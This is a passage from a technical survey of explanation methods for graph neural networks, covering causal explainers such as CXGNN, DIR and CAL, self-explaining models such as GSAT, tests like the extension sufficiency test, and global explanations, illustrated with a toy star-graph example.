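Behnam and Wang (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models*, present CXGNN as the first GNN explainer based on causal inference. They argue that earlier methods such as Gem only borrow causal concepts. In their motivating example, which resembles the green leaf example, a house motif determines the label but often occurs with a tree as its base, so a GNN may learn the tree instead. They want an explainer to return the house, but if the GNN learned the tree, the tree causes its output.

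CXGNN takes each node $v$ in turn as a reference node and builds a causal structure around it. The observed variables are the labels of $v$ and of all nodes within $k$ steps, with $k = 2$ in the experiments. The hidden variables are a "node effect" for each neighbour and an "edge effect" for each edge at $v$. An exact structural causal model would need a table with one row for every combination of the hidden variables. Even the paper's toy graph, with four nodes and three edges, has seven binary hidden variables and so needs 128 rows.

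To avoid such tables, CXGNN uses a neural causal model, a structural causal model whose functions are neural networks. Each node's function returns 0 or 1, with a probability that a small network computes from randomly drawn node and edge effects. The paper estimates the effect on $v$ of intervening on a neighbour $v_i$ as

$$p(y_v \mid do(v_i)) \approx \frac{1}{|N_{\leq k}(v)|} \sum_{v_i \in N_{\leq k}(v)} \;\prod_{(v, v_j)} \hat{f}_{v_i}(\hat{u}_{v_j}, \hat{u}_{v,v_j}),$$

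where $\hat{f}_{v_i}$ is the function for $v_i$ and the $\hat{u}$ are the random effects. As printed, the right-hand side averages over all neighbours, so it has the same value whichever neighbour we intervene on. Averaging these effects over the direct neighbours of $v$ gives $p(y_v)$, and CXGNN trains the networks to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\sum_{y_v} y_v \log p(y_v).$$

CXGNN trains a neural causal model for each node, then computes each node's expressivity, $\sum_{y_v} y_v\, p(y_v)$. With labels 0 and 1, this is the probability of label 1. The explanation is the subgraph belonging to the node with the highest expressivity.

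What CXGNN explains therefore depends on $y_v$. Behnam and Wang describe it as the node's "true label", and in their artificial graphs they set it to 1 if the node belongs to the planted motif and to 0 otherwise. The loss doesn't include the GNN's outputs, weights, messages or node states. The paper's overview allows for a "ground truth or predicted label", but these GNNs classify whole graphs, so they don't predict node labels that could replace $y_v$.

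If we swapped the counting model for the green-leaf model, CXGNN would return the same explanation, although the two outputs have different causes, so it can't be explaining the GNN. Its training also uses the answer it is supposed to find, raising the probability of label 1 for nodes in the motif and lowering it for the others. CXGNN then picks the node with the highest probability. Behnam and Wang report that the loss falls steadily for motif nodes and stays relatively high for others, which they take as a sign that the method tends to find the causal subgraph. But the two kinds of node have different training labels, and that alone could make their loss curves differ.

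The paper also gives a proof that a structural causal model exists for any GNN. The proof pairs the observed variables with the GNN's node states and the hidden variables with its messages. This pairing doesn't help here because nothing in the training makes the neural causal model reproduce those states or messages.

Behnam and Wang's strictest test measures the percentage of graphs whose explanation contains exactly the motif's nodes. They used 500 test graphs per artificial data set, with either a Barabási–Albert graph or a tree as the base. OrphicX, one of the competing methods, looks for causal factors in a GNN's internal representations.

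| Base and motif | CXGNN | OrphicX | RC-Explainer | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barabási–Albert, house | 100% | 39.0% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Barabási–Albert, grid | 44.0% | 43.0% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Barabási–Albert, ring | 67.6% | 5.0% | 49.6% | 2.2% |
| Tree, house | 99.4% | 1.4% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Tree, ring | 61.2% | 21.0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Tree, grid | 46.0% | 33.0% | 0% | 0.2% |

CXGNN's lead is weak evidence that it can explain a GNN, because only CXGNN received the motif as a training label. On two sets of molecules, its rate of exact matches was only about 30%. When the paper also counts any explanation that lies inside the true one and has at least 60% of its size, the rates rise to 66.7% and 75.0%.

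Some of these figures also conflict with the paper's figures for the average share of an explanation's nodes that belong to the true explanation. That share is 100% for every exact match, so the average for trees with houses must be at least 99.4%, but the paper reports 61.7%. For the molecules, the two averages must be at least 66.7% and 75.0%, but the paper reports 21.4% and 16.4%.

### Subgraphs that stay predictive

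Two other methods, DIR and CAL, look for causes of the label by training a new GNN. They can't explain an existing model, and their subgraphs may not explain even the new model's predictions.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, divide a graph into the cause $C$ and the remainder $S$, and assume that

$$Y = f_Y(C), \qquad Y \perp S \mid C.$$

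The second condition means that, once we know $C$, the remainder $S$ gives no further information about the label. $C$ and $S$ may still be correlated, as the blue majority and the green leaf are. These correlations can change from one source of data, or environment, to another, while $f_Y$ stays the same. So a part of the graph that predicts the label equally well in every environment is a candidate for the cause.

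DIR has only one training set and creates environments by swapping. One network scores the edges, and a fixed share of them, for example the top 40%, becomes the candidate cause. DIR then replaces the rest of the graph with the rest of another training graph and predicts the original label. If $R(s)$ is the prediction error when the remainder is $s$, the training objective is

$$\min\; \mathbb{E}_s[R(s)] + \lambda\, \text{Var}_s[R(s)].$$

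If the candidate cause is the star's blue and red edges, swapping moves the green leaves around at random, and counting the blue and red edges still gives the right label every time. If the candidate is the green edge, swapping exchanges the blue and red leaves, but each green leaf stays with its original label and so predicts it correctly 95% of the time in every environment. The variance is close to zero for the green shortcut too, so DIR prefers the blue and red edges only because they predict the label correctly more often.

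This advantage would disappear if all positive stars had a green leaf and no negative ones did, because the two candidates would then tie. If the colour majority matched the label for only 90% of stars and the green leaf still matched the label for 95%, the green leaf would win. The assumption $Y \perp S \mid C$ rules out the second case, which could arise if somebody attached the green leaves after seeing the labels. Wu and colleagues prove that the true cause satisfies their principle and argue that DIR can recover it under a uniqueness condition, which presumably excludes ties.

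The training data alone can't confirm these assumptions. Jiang, Liu and Xiong (2023), in *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality*, describe randomised trials as the standard way to identify causal effects. Without such a trial, researchers need assumptions that they can test or experts can verify.

The experiments for DIR used 18,000 artificial graphs, each with one of three motifs attached to one of three bases. The motif determined the label, but in the most biased training set each motif came with its own typical base 90% of the time. On test graphs with random pairings, an ordinary GNN was right 33.6% of the time, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing, and DIR was right 39.9% of the time. Most of the edges DIR selected on these graphs were not part of the cause of the label. Only 19% of its five top-ranked edges belonged to the motif, compared with 15% for the best competing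 method, and even with unbiased training data DIR's figure was 26%.

CAL, the method of Sui and colleagues, splits each graph with a learned mask and its inverse. Its loss has three terms. One trains the model to predict the label from the masked part, and another pushes the prediction from the remainder towards equal probabilities for all classes. The third adds a random other graph's remainder to the masked part and requires the original label again. This last term follows the backdoor adjustment,

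$$P(Y \mid do(C)) = \sum_s P(Y \mid C, s)\, P(s),$$

which weights each remainder by how common it is overall, regardless of which $C$ it usually accompanies. CAL adds the internal representations instead of joining the graphs themselves, since joined pieces of two molecules might break the rules of chemistry.

In one test of CAL, 90% of houses in the training data appeared with a tree, but only 10% of the other motifs did. A GIN's accuracy on unbiased test graphs was 89.6%, and CAL raised it to 95.3%. Without the bias, the figures were almost equal, at 96.7% and 96.9%. So CAL makes the model less dependent on the shortcut.

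It is less clear that the mask isolates the cause. On the star, a mask that keeps every edge, including the green one, satisfies all three terms of the loss if the model ignores the green leaf. Sui and colleagues reject such a mask on the grounds that the causal part has more mutual information with the label than the full graph has, but part of a graph can't contain more information about the label than the whole. In their pictures, however, the highest scores fall almost entirely on the planted motifs, so the masks may work better in practice than the loss guarantees.

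### Planted motifs as the correct answer

CXGNN and DIR both count agreement with planted motifs as success. However, *BAGEL* (2022) warns that it isn't always clear whether a model used the planted motif. *Zorro* (2021) compares collecting the true explanation of a prediction to asking the model what it was thinking.

For the green-leaf model, an explainer that returns the eight blue and red edges gets a perfect score on this kind of test, and one that returns the green edge gets zero. Fidelity ranks the two explainers in the opposite order.

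A model may also use only part of the motif. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the square or the triangle inside a house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, just as the whole house did. An explainer that returned the triangle would score lower for omitting half of the house's edges, even if the triangle was all the model used. The paper proposes finding the smallest motif that works for the particular GNN and using that as the correct answer. The retraining test of Amara and colleagues also checks the motif instead of assuming it is correct.

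*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022), which introduced CF², justifies scores for necessity and sufficiency by showing that they correlate strongly with agreement with the known motifs on three data sets. This is good evidence for the scores only if the models learned the motifs. For the green-leaf model, the scores would disagree with the motif-based measure, and that would count in the scores' favour.

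For molecules, the cause of the label may be uncertain. Many papers treat NO₂ and NH₂ groups as the correct explanation of mutagenicity, but Behnam and Wang cite a finding from the Gem paper that 32% of non-mutagenic graphs contain one of them.

### Explanations judged by generalisation

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* proposes a score that doesn't require a known motif. Its premise is that the causes of a label still predict it when the data change, so a correct explanation should help a new model generalise.

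The procedure first runs an explainer on an ordinary GNN and keeps the top 30% of each graph's nodes. It finds the connected subgraph that occurs most often among them and marks all its occurrences as important. It then trains a new GNN with a penalty on the gradients of all other nodes, which discourages the model from using them. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) compares the accuracy $A$ of the guided and the ordinary GNN on shifted data:

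$$\text{EGS} = \frac{A_{\text{guided}} - A_{\text{ordinary}}}{A_{\text{ordinary}}} \times 100\%.$$

Suppose the ordinary GNN is our green-leaf model, and half of all stars in the shifted data have a green leaf, regardless of label. The model's accuracy then falls to 50%. A correct explanation gives the green edge, and a new model that uses only this edge also gets 50%, for an EGS of 0. An incorrect explanation might give the blue and red edges, and a new model that uses them can reach 100% accuracy, for an EGS of 100%. When a model has learned a shortcut, the score therefore favours an explainer that describes the model incorrectly.

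The paper's experiments used 11,200 GNNs trained on two artificial and two molecular data sets, which were split by properties such as molecular weight. The reported gains ranged from 0.01% to 10.6% when the assumed causes were the explanations and the model was a GAT. Each figure is the highest over several shifted test sets, which favours positive results. For a GIN on molecules with fluoride and carbonyl groups, using the assumed causes reduced accuracy in two of the four splits.

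Explanations from eight explainers generally helped less than the assumed causes did. On graphs with planted triangles, many of the explainers scored exactly 0 because their most frequent subgraph was a path of three nodes. Such paths occur throughout these graphs, so the procedure marked every node as important and left none to penalise.

Before training in the molecular experiments, the researchers removed every positive molecule that lacked the assumed cause and every negative one that contained it. The assumed cause therefore matches the label perfectly in the remaining data, though not in the original data. The gains show that guiding a GNN towards such a feature often helps, but they can't show that the feature causes mutations.

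### From the model to the molecule

*Quantifying Explanation Quality* gives drug discovery as a field where explanations need to identify the true causes. A chemist wants to know an antibiotic's pharmacophore, the arrangement of atoms responsible for its effect. An explanation of a model can help identify it only if the model is less likely to depend on features that merely accompany the effect than on features that cause it.

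An explanation of the model is evidence about what causes the label only if the explanation is right about the model, which one can check by intervening on the input. The model must also predict better than the available shortcuts would allow. If it classifies 99% of the stars correctly, it can't be relying on the green leaf alone, because the green leaf matches the label for only 95%. A more direct check is to test the model on cases where the possible causes predict different labels, such as stars with a green leaf and a red majority, or molecules with carbon rings but no nitro group. If the data contain no such cases, the model may have learned either feature, and an explanation showing which one it learned is no evidence about which one causes the label.

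Even a model that passes these checks can mislead a chemist about causes outside the graph. Suppose the usual way of making a set of nitro compounds leaves behind a mutagenic impurity, and the nitro groups themselves are harmless. The nitro group would then predict the test results in all the available data, and removing it from the input would change the model's output. The chemist would have to test a purified sample to find the real cause.

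A chemist can use the explanation to decide which experiment to do first. If it highlights a nitro group, the chemist can make two pure compounds that differ only in that group and run the Ames test on both. If the results differed, that would be direct evidence that the group affects mutagenicity in that molecule, and similar results in other molecules would support a more general claim.

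## Models that choose their own explanation

The explainers described so far mostly take a finished GNN and try to work out afterwards what it used. A self-explaining GNN selects a subgraph each time it makes a prediction, and predicts from that subgraph. It has an extractor $e$, which picks the subgraph $R$, and a classifier $g$, which turns $R$ into an output:

$$R = e(G), \qquad f(G) = g(R).$$

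The argument for trusting such explanations is that the classifier receives only $R$, so everything the prediction rests on must be in $R$. The classifier also trains on extracted subgraphs, so they are familiar inputs, unlike a cut-up molecule given to an ordinary GNN. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) checked several of these models early on and found limitations both in the models and in the measures of faithfulness.

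### How GSAT selects edges

A standard example is GSAT, short for Graph Stochastic Attention. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, designed it to limit how much information the subgraph carries, not how many edges it has. The relevant parts of a graph can vary a lot in size. In their example, a group that makes a molecule hard to dissolve may be a single chlorine atom or a structure with ten carbons. In terms of mutual information, the goal is

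$$\max_R\; MI(R, Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad MI(R, G) \leq \gamma,$$

where $Y$ is the label and $\gamma$ is the limit. GSAT enforces the limit with randomness. Each training pass has four steps:

1. A GNN computes the node states for the whole graph.
2. A small network reads the states at the two ends of each edge and gives the edge a probability $p_{uv}$.
3. GSAT keeps the edge with that probability and otherwise drops it.
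4. The same GNN, with a different last layer, predicts the label from what remains.

Neither mutual information can be computed exactly, so GSAT minimises a bound:

$$-\log P(Y \mid R) + \beta \sum_{(u,v)} c(p_{uv}), \qquad c(p) = (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r} + p\log\frac{p}{r}$$

The constant $r$ is the probability that an uninformative edge gets. The penalty $c$ is 0 at a probability of $r$. If $r$ is 0.7, for example, the penalty rises to 0.36 at a probability of 1 and to 1.20 at a probability of 0. An edge that comes and goes at random can't carry reliable information, so GSAT incurs a penalty for every edge it makes reliable. The edges with probabilities near 1 form the explanation. The others still reach the classifier in about 70% of training passes, so the claim that the classifier receives only the explanation is not quite true for GSAT.

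Suppose the classifier is the star's counting rule. If all eight edges have a probability of 0.7, the penalty is 0 and the output is "positive" in 76% of samples. Four blue edges are enough to guarantee "positive", so the smallest penalty that guarantees it comes from raising the probabilities of four blue edges to 1. The penalty is then about 0.36 per raised edge, or 1.43 in total.

Miao and colleagues reported that their explanations matched the known answers up to 20% better than those of earlier methods, and that accuracy improved by up to 5%. They also found a weakness in methods that learn a mask for a finished model. On Mutag, PGExplainer and GraphMask picked good explanations in the first five to ten rounds of training, but the explanations then got much worse even as the losses kept falling, so a user who doesn't know the right answer can't tell when to stop.

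### A label encoded in the choice

GSAT trains the classifier together with the extractor, and nothing in the loss requires the classifier to count. The extractor receives the whole graph, so it can compute the label itself and pass it on through its choice of subgraph. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, show this with a task much like the star. Each graph contains red and blue nodes linked at random, plus one green and one violet node without links. The label is "positive" if blue nodes outnumber red ones. The following model is always right:

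| Graph | Extractor selects | Classifier outputs |
|---|---|---|
| More blue nodes than red | The violet node | "positive" |
| Otherwise | The green node | "negative" |

The green leaf in the previous section was a shortcut because it accompanied most of the positive labels. The green and violet nodes here are in every graph, so their presence carries no information about the label. But a user who sees a violet node highlighted in every positive graph will conclude that violet matters. Swapping the two nodes' roles would reverse the explanations without changing the model's accuracy.

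In the structural causal model, the colours determine the extractor's choice of $R$, and $R$ determines the output. The argument for self-explaining GNNs covers only the second link. $R$ contains everything the classifier depends on, but it need not contain what determined the extractor's choice.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Azzolin and colleagues prove that such a model can be an optimal solution to the training problem. They assume that:

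- a fixed rule determines the label of every graph;
- every graph contains the same set of nodes, one for each class, which they call an anchor set;
- the extractor gives each node either the top score of 1 or the bottom score, which is $r$ for GSAT and 0 for some other models;
- the explanation contains at least one node.

Then there is an extractor and a classifier that explain every prediction with a single anchor node and still reach the lowest possible expected loss. The theorem covers GSAT, CAL and three other models. For GSAT, the first term of the loss is 0 because the classifier is always right. Exactly one node has a score of 1, and the explanation can't be empty, so the penalty can't be lower. With $r = 0.7$ and nodes scored instead of edges, the penalty is 0.36, compared with 2.85 for an explanation that marks all eight red and blue leaves of our star, so the uninformative explanation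 has a lower loss than the complete one.

The proof also lets GSAT's classifier compare the two anchor nodes' scores directly. If the classifier instead received whole nodes drawn at random, the unselected anchor node would appear 70% of the time and obscure the encoded label. To prevent this, the extractor would have to lower that node's score to 0, raising the penalty to 0.36 + 1.20 = 1.56, slightly more than the 1.43 for four blue edges. But a star with four red leaves needs five reliable blue edges, with a penalty of 1.78, so for stars with at least four red leaves, encoding the label has the lower penalty even under random sampling.

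CAL's causal terms don't rule out the solution either. CAL requires the classifier to give all classes equal probability based on the remainder of the graph. A classifier that ignores the remainder meets this requirement no matter how much the remainder would reveal about the label.

A second theorem replaces the anchor nodes with subgraphs that need not occur in every graph. If these subgraphs are no larger than the true explanation, the model can reach a loss at least as low by selecting them as by selecting the true explanation.

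Both theorems show that such solutions exist, not that training will find them. The extractor must also be able to compute the label. In the experiments, every node's update included a sum over the whole graph, so even an unlinked violet node could receive the result of the count. In the star, the hub's state is enough to compute the label.

### Testing every extension

The usual fidelity scores can miss this failure. Take a graph with a red majority, which the model explains by its green node. If we keep only that node, no red or blue nodes remain, so the model selects green again and the output stays "negative", which makes the explanation look sufficient. If we delete the green node instead, the classifier has nothing to base its prediction on and either output is equally likely, so the explanation also looks necessary. In one sense it is, because the classifier does depend on the green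 node, which is why Azzolin and colleagues consider necessity tests unsuitable for finding the problem.

Their alternative, the extension sufficiency test (EST), keeps the explanation and varies everything else:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two outputs, and $G'$ runs over all graphs that contain the explanation and lie within the original graph. A large value means that something outside the explanation can change the prediction. In the example, keeping the green node and the blue nodes and dropping the red ones is enough to change it. Most graphs have too many extensions to try them all, so the researchers draw 50 samples, keeping each node and edge outside the explanation with probability one half, and take the largest change.

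A single blue edge of the star fails the test, because adding one red edge gives a sum of 0 and the output "negative". In all, 29 of its 128 extensions are "negative". For two blue edges, 7 of 64 extensions are "negative", and for three, 1 of 32 is, the one that adds all the red edges and no other blue edge. Four blue edges pass. Sampling can miss a rare failure. If each sample keeps each of the other edges with probability 1/2, 50 samples will miss the one "negative" extension of three blue edges about a fifth of the time.

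### How often the tests reject bad explanations

Someone who controls the training of a self-explaining GNN can also plant misleading explanations on purpose, usually with little loss of accuracy. Azzolin and colleagues used such models as a benchmark because they knew in advance that the explanations were wrong, so a good test should reject nearly all of them. They trained three self-explaining GNNs on four data sets. The models were GSAT, DIR and SMGNN, the last of which penalises the size of the explanation. The planted explanations consisted of green or violet nodes, background pixels in images of digits, carbon or hydrogen atoms in molecules, and commas or full stops in sentences.

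The table gives the percentage of explanations that each test rejected, as a range over the three models. "Swap" replaces the rest of the graph with the rest of another graph with the same label. "Score noise" disturbs the extractor's scores instead of the graph.

| Data set | Fid⁻ | Fid⁺ | Robust Fid⁻ | Swap | Score noise | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12–32 | 15–27 | 0–11 | 0–3 | 5–50 | 48–49 |
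| Digits | 65–93 | 38–58 | 99 | 99 | 91–95 | 100 |
| Molecules | 21–70 | 4–5 | 70–75 | 99 | 55–69 | 94–97 |
| Sentences | 8–51 | 9–44 | 4–14 | 7–14 | 23–42 | 49–62 |

Robust Fid⁻ is low for coloured nodes because it deletes only edges, while the label depends only on the nodes. The swap also gives low figures because it brings in a graph with the same label, and therefore the same majority, so the output should not change.

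EST has the highest rejection rate in most cases, but it accepts about half of the planted explanations on two data sets, probably in part because it takes few samples. In a graph with 40 blue nodes and 20 red ones, keeping each node with probability 1/2 leaves a blue majority more than 99% of the time. With more samples, EST's rejection rate for GSAT on the coloured nodes rose to about 65%.

A test that rejected everything would also do well on this benchmark, so as a control the researchers trained models whose explanations contained all the relevant information, such as every blue node of a positive graph. EST rejected 1% of these explanations for coloured nodes and 1–7% for digits, while the swap rejected 76–93% for coloured nodes and 35–86% for digits. The swap's success on planted digit explanations is therefore little evidence that it can tell bad explanations from good ones.

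Explanations that match human expectations can still have this problem. In another experiment, models highlighted the digit almost perfectly but also relied on coloured patches in the image. Changing the patches' colours cut accuracy from nearly 100% to between 0.1% and 3.4%.

### Cases from ordinary training

Misleading explanations also arose when nobody planted them. Azzolin and colleagues trained the three models with their usual losses, but chose settings that favour small explanations. The last column describes explanations they examined from individual runs.

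| Data set and model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes, GSAT | 100% | 59.3% | One red node for "negative", one blue node for "positive" |
| Coloured nodes, DIR | 98.0% | 70.2% | The violet node for "negative", one blue node for "positive" |
| Coloured nodes, SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet nodes for "negative", nothing for "positive" |
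| Digits, GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit and some background |
| Digits, SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
| Molecules, GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | Single atoms |
| Sentences, GSAT | 84.0% | 0% | The whole graph |
| Sentences, DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | Punctuation and common words |
| Sentences, SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |

The same method can succeed on one data set and fail on another. SMGNN picks out meaningful words in sentences but background pixels in digits, and its accuracy is high on both, so accuracy does not reveal the failure. The quality of an explanation also depends on the settings. DIR normally kept 50% of the nodes in the coloured graphs, but here it kept only 1%, which is a single node in most of them. A model that has to explain a count with one node will almost certainly explain it poorly.

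GSAT's run on the coloured nodes most closely resembles the star. A single blue node looks like a sensible explanation, and Fid⁻ rejected only 0.9% of that run's explanations. EST rejected 58.7%, because the prediction also depends on all the other red and blue nodes.

### False alarms and redundant explanations

The extension test alters graphs, so it has the same problem with unfamiliar graphs as other deletion tests. The model described earlier was trained on stars with 6 to 12 leaves and subtracts 2 from the sum for each edge short of six. Four blue edges on their own give 4 − 4 = 0, so the model outputs "negative" and the explanation fails the test, but only on stars smaller than any in the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept such false alarms to keep the test cautious, arguing that wrongly trusting an explanation does more harm than wrongly rejecting one.

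The test also can't detect irrelevant material. An explanation containing all eight edges of the star passes, because the only extension of the whole graph is the graph itself. This is how GSAT's explanations of sentences got their rejection rate of 0%. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found that irrelevant material is common when a model has only a weak incentive to be concise, and that it causes models trained from different random starts to give different explanations. But too strong an incentive encourages the model to encode the label, so designers have to balance the two risks.

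### Smallest, guaranteed and faithful explanations

Even without encoded labels, the losses of self-explaining GNNs may aim for the wrong kind of subgraph. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, compare three definitions of an explanation:

- A **trivial explanation** is a smallest subgraph that gives the same prediction as the full graph.
- A **prime-implicant explanation** guarantees the prediction. Every extension of it within the graph gives the same output, and no smaller part of it has this property.
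- A **faithful explanation** scores high on both sufficiency and necessity when parts of the graph change at random.

If $\Delta$ is 1 when a change alters the label and 0 otherwise, the faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of

$$\text{Suf} = \exp(-\mathbb{E}[\Delta]) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Nec} = 1 - \exp(-\mathbb{E}[\Delta]),$$

where the changes affect the rest of the graph for Suf and the explanation itself for Nec. On the star, with a coin toss deciding whether to delete each edge, the scores are:

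| Explanation | Suf | Nec | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blue edge (trivial) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Four blue edges (prime implicant) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| All five blue edges | 1 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| All eight edges | 1 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The three definitions give three different explanations of the same prediction. The 2025 paper proves that the losses of GSAT and similar models are lowest for the trivial explanation if the extractor's scores are all-or-nothing and the classifier gives the true label of any graph it receives. The second condition rules out the green and violet trick, because a violet node alone has no blue majority. The 2026 paper drops this condition, which allows a classifier that merely decodes the extractor's choice.

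Trivial explanations aren't always bad. If the label depends on whether a graph contains a certain motif, as in many tests of explainers, a trivial explanation of a positive graph is also a prime implicant, because adding edges can't remove the motif. Trivial explanations become a problem when the label depends on a property of the whole graph, such as a majority or the absence of isolated nodes.

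For such labels, trivial explanations may not distinguish two models. For example, our counting model and a model that outputs "positive" if there is any blue leaf have the same trivial explanations on every star that both label "positive", namely each single blue edge. A global explanation built from these couldn't distinguish the two models, however many stars it covered. Prime implicants can, because the second model always needs just one blue edge, while the counting model needs one more blue edge than the star has red leaves.

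Prime implicants have drawbacks too. With 40 red leaves, the explanation would have 41 edges, none of them red. Finding prime implicants can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the graph. Azzolin and colleagues therefore propose adding a second, readable model that works on node features without the graph structure. In the star, that model could do the counting, leaving the GNN to detect motifs. On three artificial and five real data sets, the combination predicted about as well as ordinary self-explaining GNNs, or better.

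### Running the model on its own explanation

A self-explaining GNN is self-inconsistent if it selects something different when given its own explanation as input. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that the selection changes mostly for edges or nodes that human annotators consider unimportant. They reduce the inconsistency by training the model further with a penalty on the difference between its scores for the original input and its scores for the explanation.

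An explanation can be faithful, meaning that it preserves the prediction on its own, without being self-consistent, although Tai and colleagues argue that faithfulness implies self-consistency. Suppose the extractor selects two blue edges from the full star, and one blue edge when given only those two. The output is "positive" each time, so both explanations are faithful, but they differ. Self-consistency also doesn't guarantee a meaningful explanation. The model that encodes its label is self-consistent because it selects the green node again when given only that node.

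*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* attributes the changes to message passing. The extractor computes an edge's score from the states of the two nodes it connects, and these states change when the surrounding edges get new weights. The paper suggests that some edges have strong features of their own and keep their scores, while others get theirs mainly from their surroundings. In a test of this idea with SMGNN on BA-2Motifs, the scores of the motif edges also began to vary with their surroundings as the pressure for concise explanations increased. Accuracy fell from 95–97% at weaker settings to 81% at the strongest.

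The paper's remedy needs no further training. If an edge scores $m^{(1)}$ in the first run and $m^{(2)}$ in the second, its corrected score is

$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\; (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|)\, m^{(1)}\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Agreement with the known explanations improved in all 16 combinations of four models and four data sets that used a GIN, by up to 3.9 percentage points. The effect on fidelity was mixed. For a GAT-based model on Mutagenicity, Fid⁻ got worse, rising from 0.37% to 1.22%. The correction brings explanations closer to what people expect, but there is less evidence that it brings them closer to what the model uses.

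### Explaining the extractor

When the mask is built into the model, the classifier receives only the selected subgraph, provided the extractor really removes everything else. This rules out the possibility that an optimiser found the subgraph afterwards and the model never used it. But the extractor is itself a GNN that takes the whole graph as input, and in the coloured-node example it does all the counting, so its choice needs an explanation as much as any other prediction does. One can test the complete model in the same way as an ordinary GNN, by intervening on the full input and running the extractor and classifier together.

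Designers could also restrict what the extractor can compute. If it scored each edge of the star using only the colours of the edge's two ends, a violet leaf would get the same score in every star, and the choice couldn't encode the majority. GraphMask's gates have this property on the star. But such an extractor couldn't recognise a house or a nitro group, because whether an edge belongs to one depends on the edges around it. Giving the extractor more of the graph so that it can find motifs also gives it more chance to compute the label itself.

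## Global explanations by representative graphs

Self-explaining models, like most explainers of trained models, account for one prediction at a time. Someone deciding whether to let a model screen thousands of molecules can't check a mask for each one, and would rather have a short description of how the model treats a whole class. Many researchers try to provide this by showing a few graphs that represent the class. They generate these graphs from scratch, select them from the data, or edit real graphs until the prediction changes.

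### What a global explanation must do

A good global explanation applies to many inputs and separates the classes. It should also let a reader predict what the model will do with a new graph, and we can put a number on this. If a reader who has studied the explanation $E$ expects the label $h_E(G)$ for a new graph $G$, the explanation's agreement with the model is

$$P\big(h_E(G) = f(G)\big),$$

where $f(G)$ is the model's label. Fidelity scores test whether the model's output survives a change to the graph. Agreement tests whether the reader has understood the model.

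Lv and Chen (2023), in *On Data-Aware Global Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, set out related requirements for a pattern, a small subgraph $s$ that serves as an explanation of class $c$. The model should assign the pattern itself to $c$ with high probability. The pattern should also occur in many of the graphs that the model assigns to $c$ (its support) and in few of the others (its denial):

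$$\text{support}(s) = \{G : s \subseteq G,\; f(G) = c\}, \qquad \text{denial}(s) = \{G : s \subseteq G,\; f(G) \neq c\}$$

For each requirement, they found a published method that fails it on MUTAG. SubgraphX explained the mutagenic class by a ring of six carbon atoms, but the model gave this ring alone a probability of only 0.0028 of being mutagenic. XGNN, which generates its explanations, produced a molecule containing oxygen atoms with four and six bonds, although oxygen forms at most two. GNNExplainer found a carbon ring with a nitro group attached, which the model classified as mutagenic with a probability of 0.99998. This pattern occurs in 91.2% of the mutagenic molecules but also in 84.1% of the non-mutagenic ones, so using it to identify mutagenic molecules would misclassify most of the non-mutagenic ones.

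### Why pooled masks fall short

The obvious way to get a global explanation is to pool the masks of many graphs, as GNNExplainer does to build its class prototypes. For "positive" stars, this gives the explanation "blue leaves", because the masks leave out the red edges.

To see how far this gets a reader, take stars with 6 to 12 leaves, with each size equally likely and a fair coin deciding each leaf's colour. Our model labels 42% of them "positive". A reader who knows only that blue leaves matter has to guess how many it takes:

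| Pattern | "Positive" stars that contain it | "Negative" stars that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| One blue leaf | 100% | 99% |
| Four blue leaves | 100% | 47% |
| Five blue leaves | 83% | 22% |
| Six blue leaves | 59% | 6% |
| Seven blue leaves | 33% | 0% |

The best guess is that the model answers "positive" whenever a star has at least five blue leaves. This guess agrees with the model on 80% of the stars, compared with 58% for always guessing "negative". More masks wouldn't raise the 80%.

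Pooling signed scores, such as gradients, would show that the two colours have opposite effects, but it wouldn't give the threshold. The gradients of a deep network are also rarely as uniform as the star's.

The table also points to a limit on patterns from any source. If stars can have any size, no subgraph can occur in all "positive" stars and in no "negative" ones, even if it includes red leaves. This is because a star that contains a subgraph still contains it after we add red leaves, and enough red leaves make any star "negative".

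### Patterns chosen to fit the data

Lv and Chen's own method, DAG-Explainer, takes its candidate patterns from the data set, so it can't return an impossible molecule. It looks for a small set $E$ of patterns that maximises

$$J(E) = F(E) + \lambda_1 S(E) + \lambda_2 D(E) + \lambda_3 Z(E).$$

$F$ is the average probability that the model gives the patterns for their class, and $S$ is the share of all graphs that belong to the support of at least one of them. $Z$ rewards small sets. $D$ rewards patterns that rarely occur in the other classes:

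$$D(E) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{s \in E} |\text{denial}(s)|}{N \cdot |C|},$$

where $N$ is the number of graphs and $|C|$ the number of candidate patterns. Finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in all cases, so DAG-Explainer builds the set one pattern at a time, choosing at random among the candidates that improve the score most. Lv and Chen prove a lower bound on how good the result will be.

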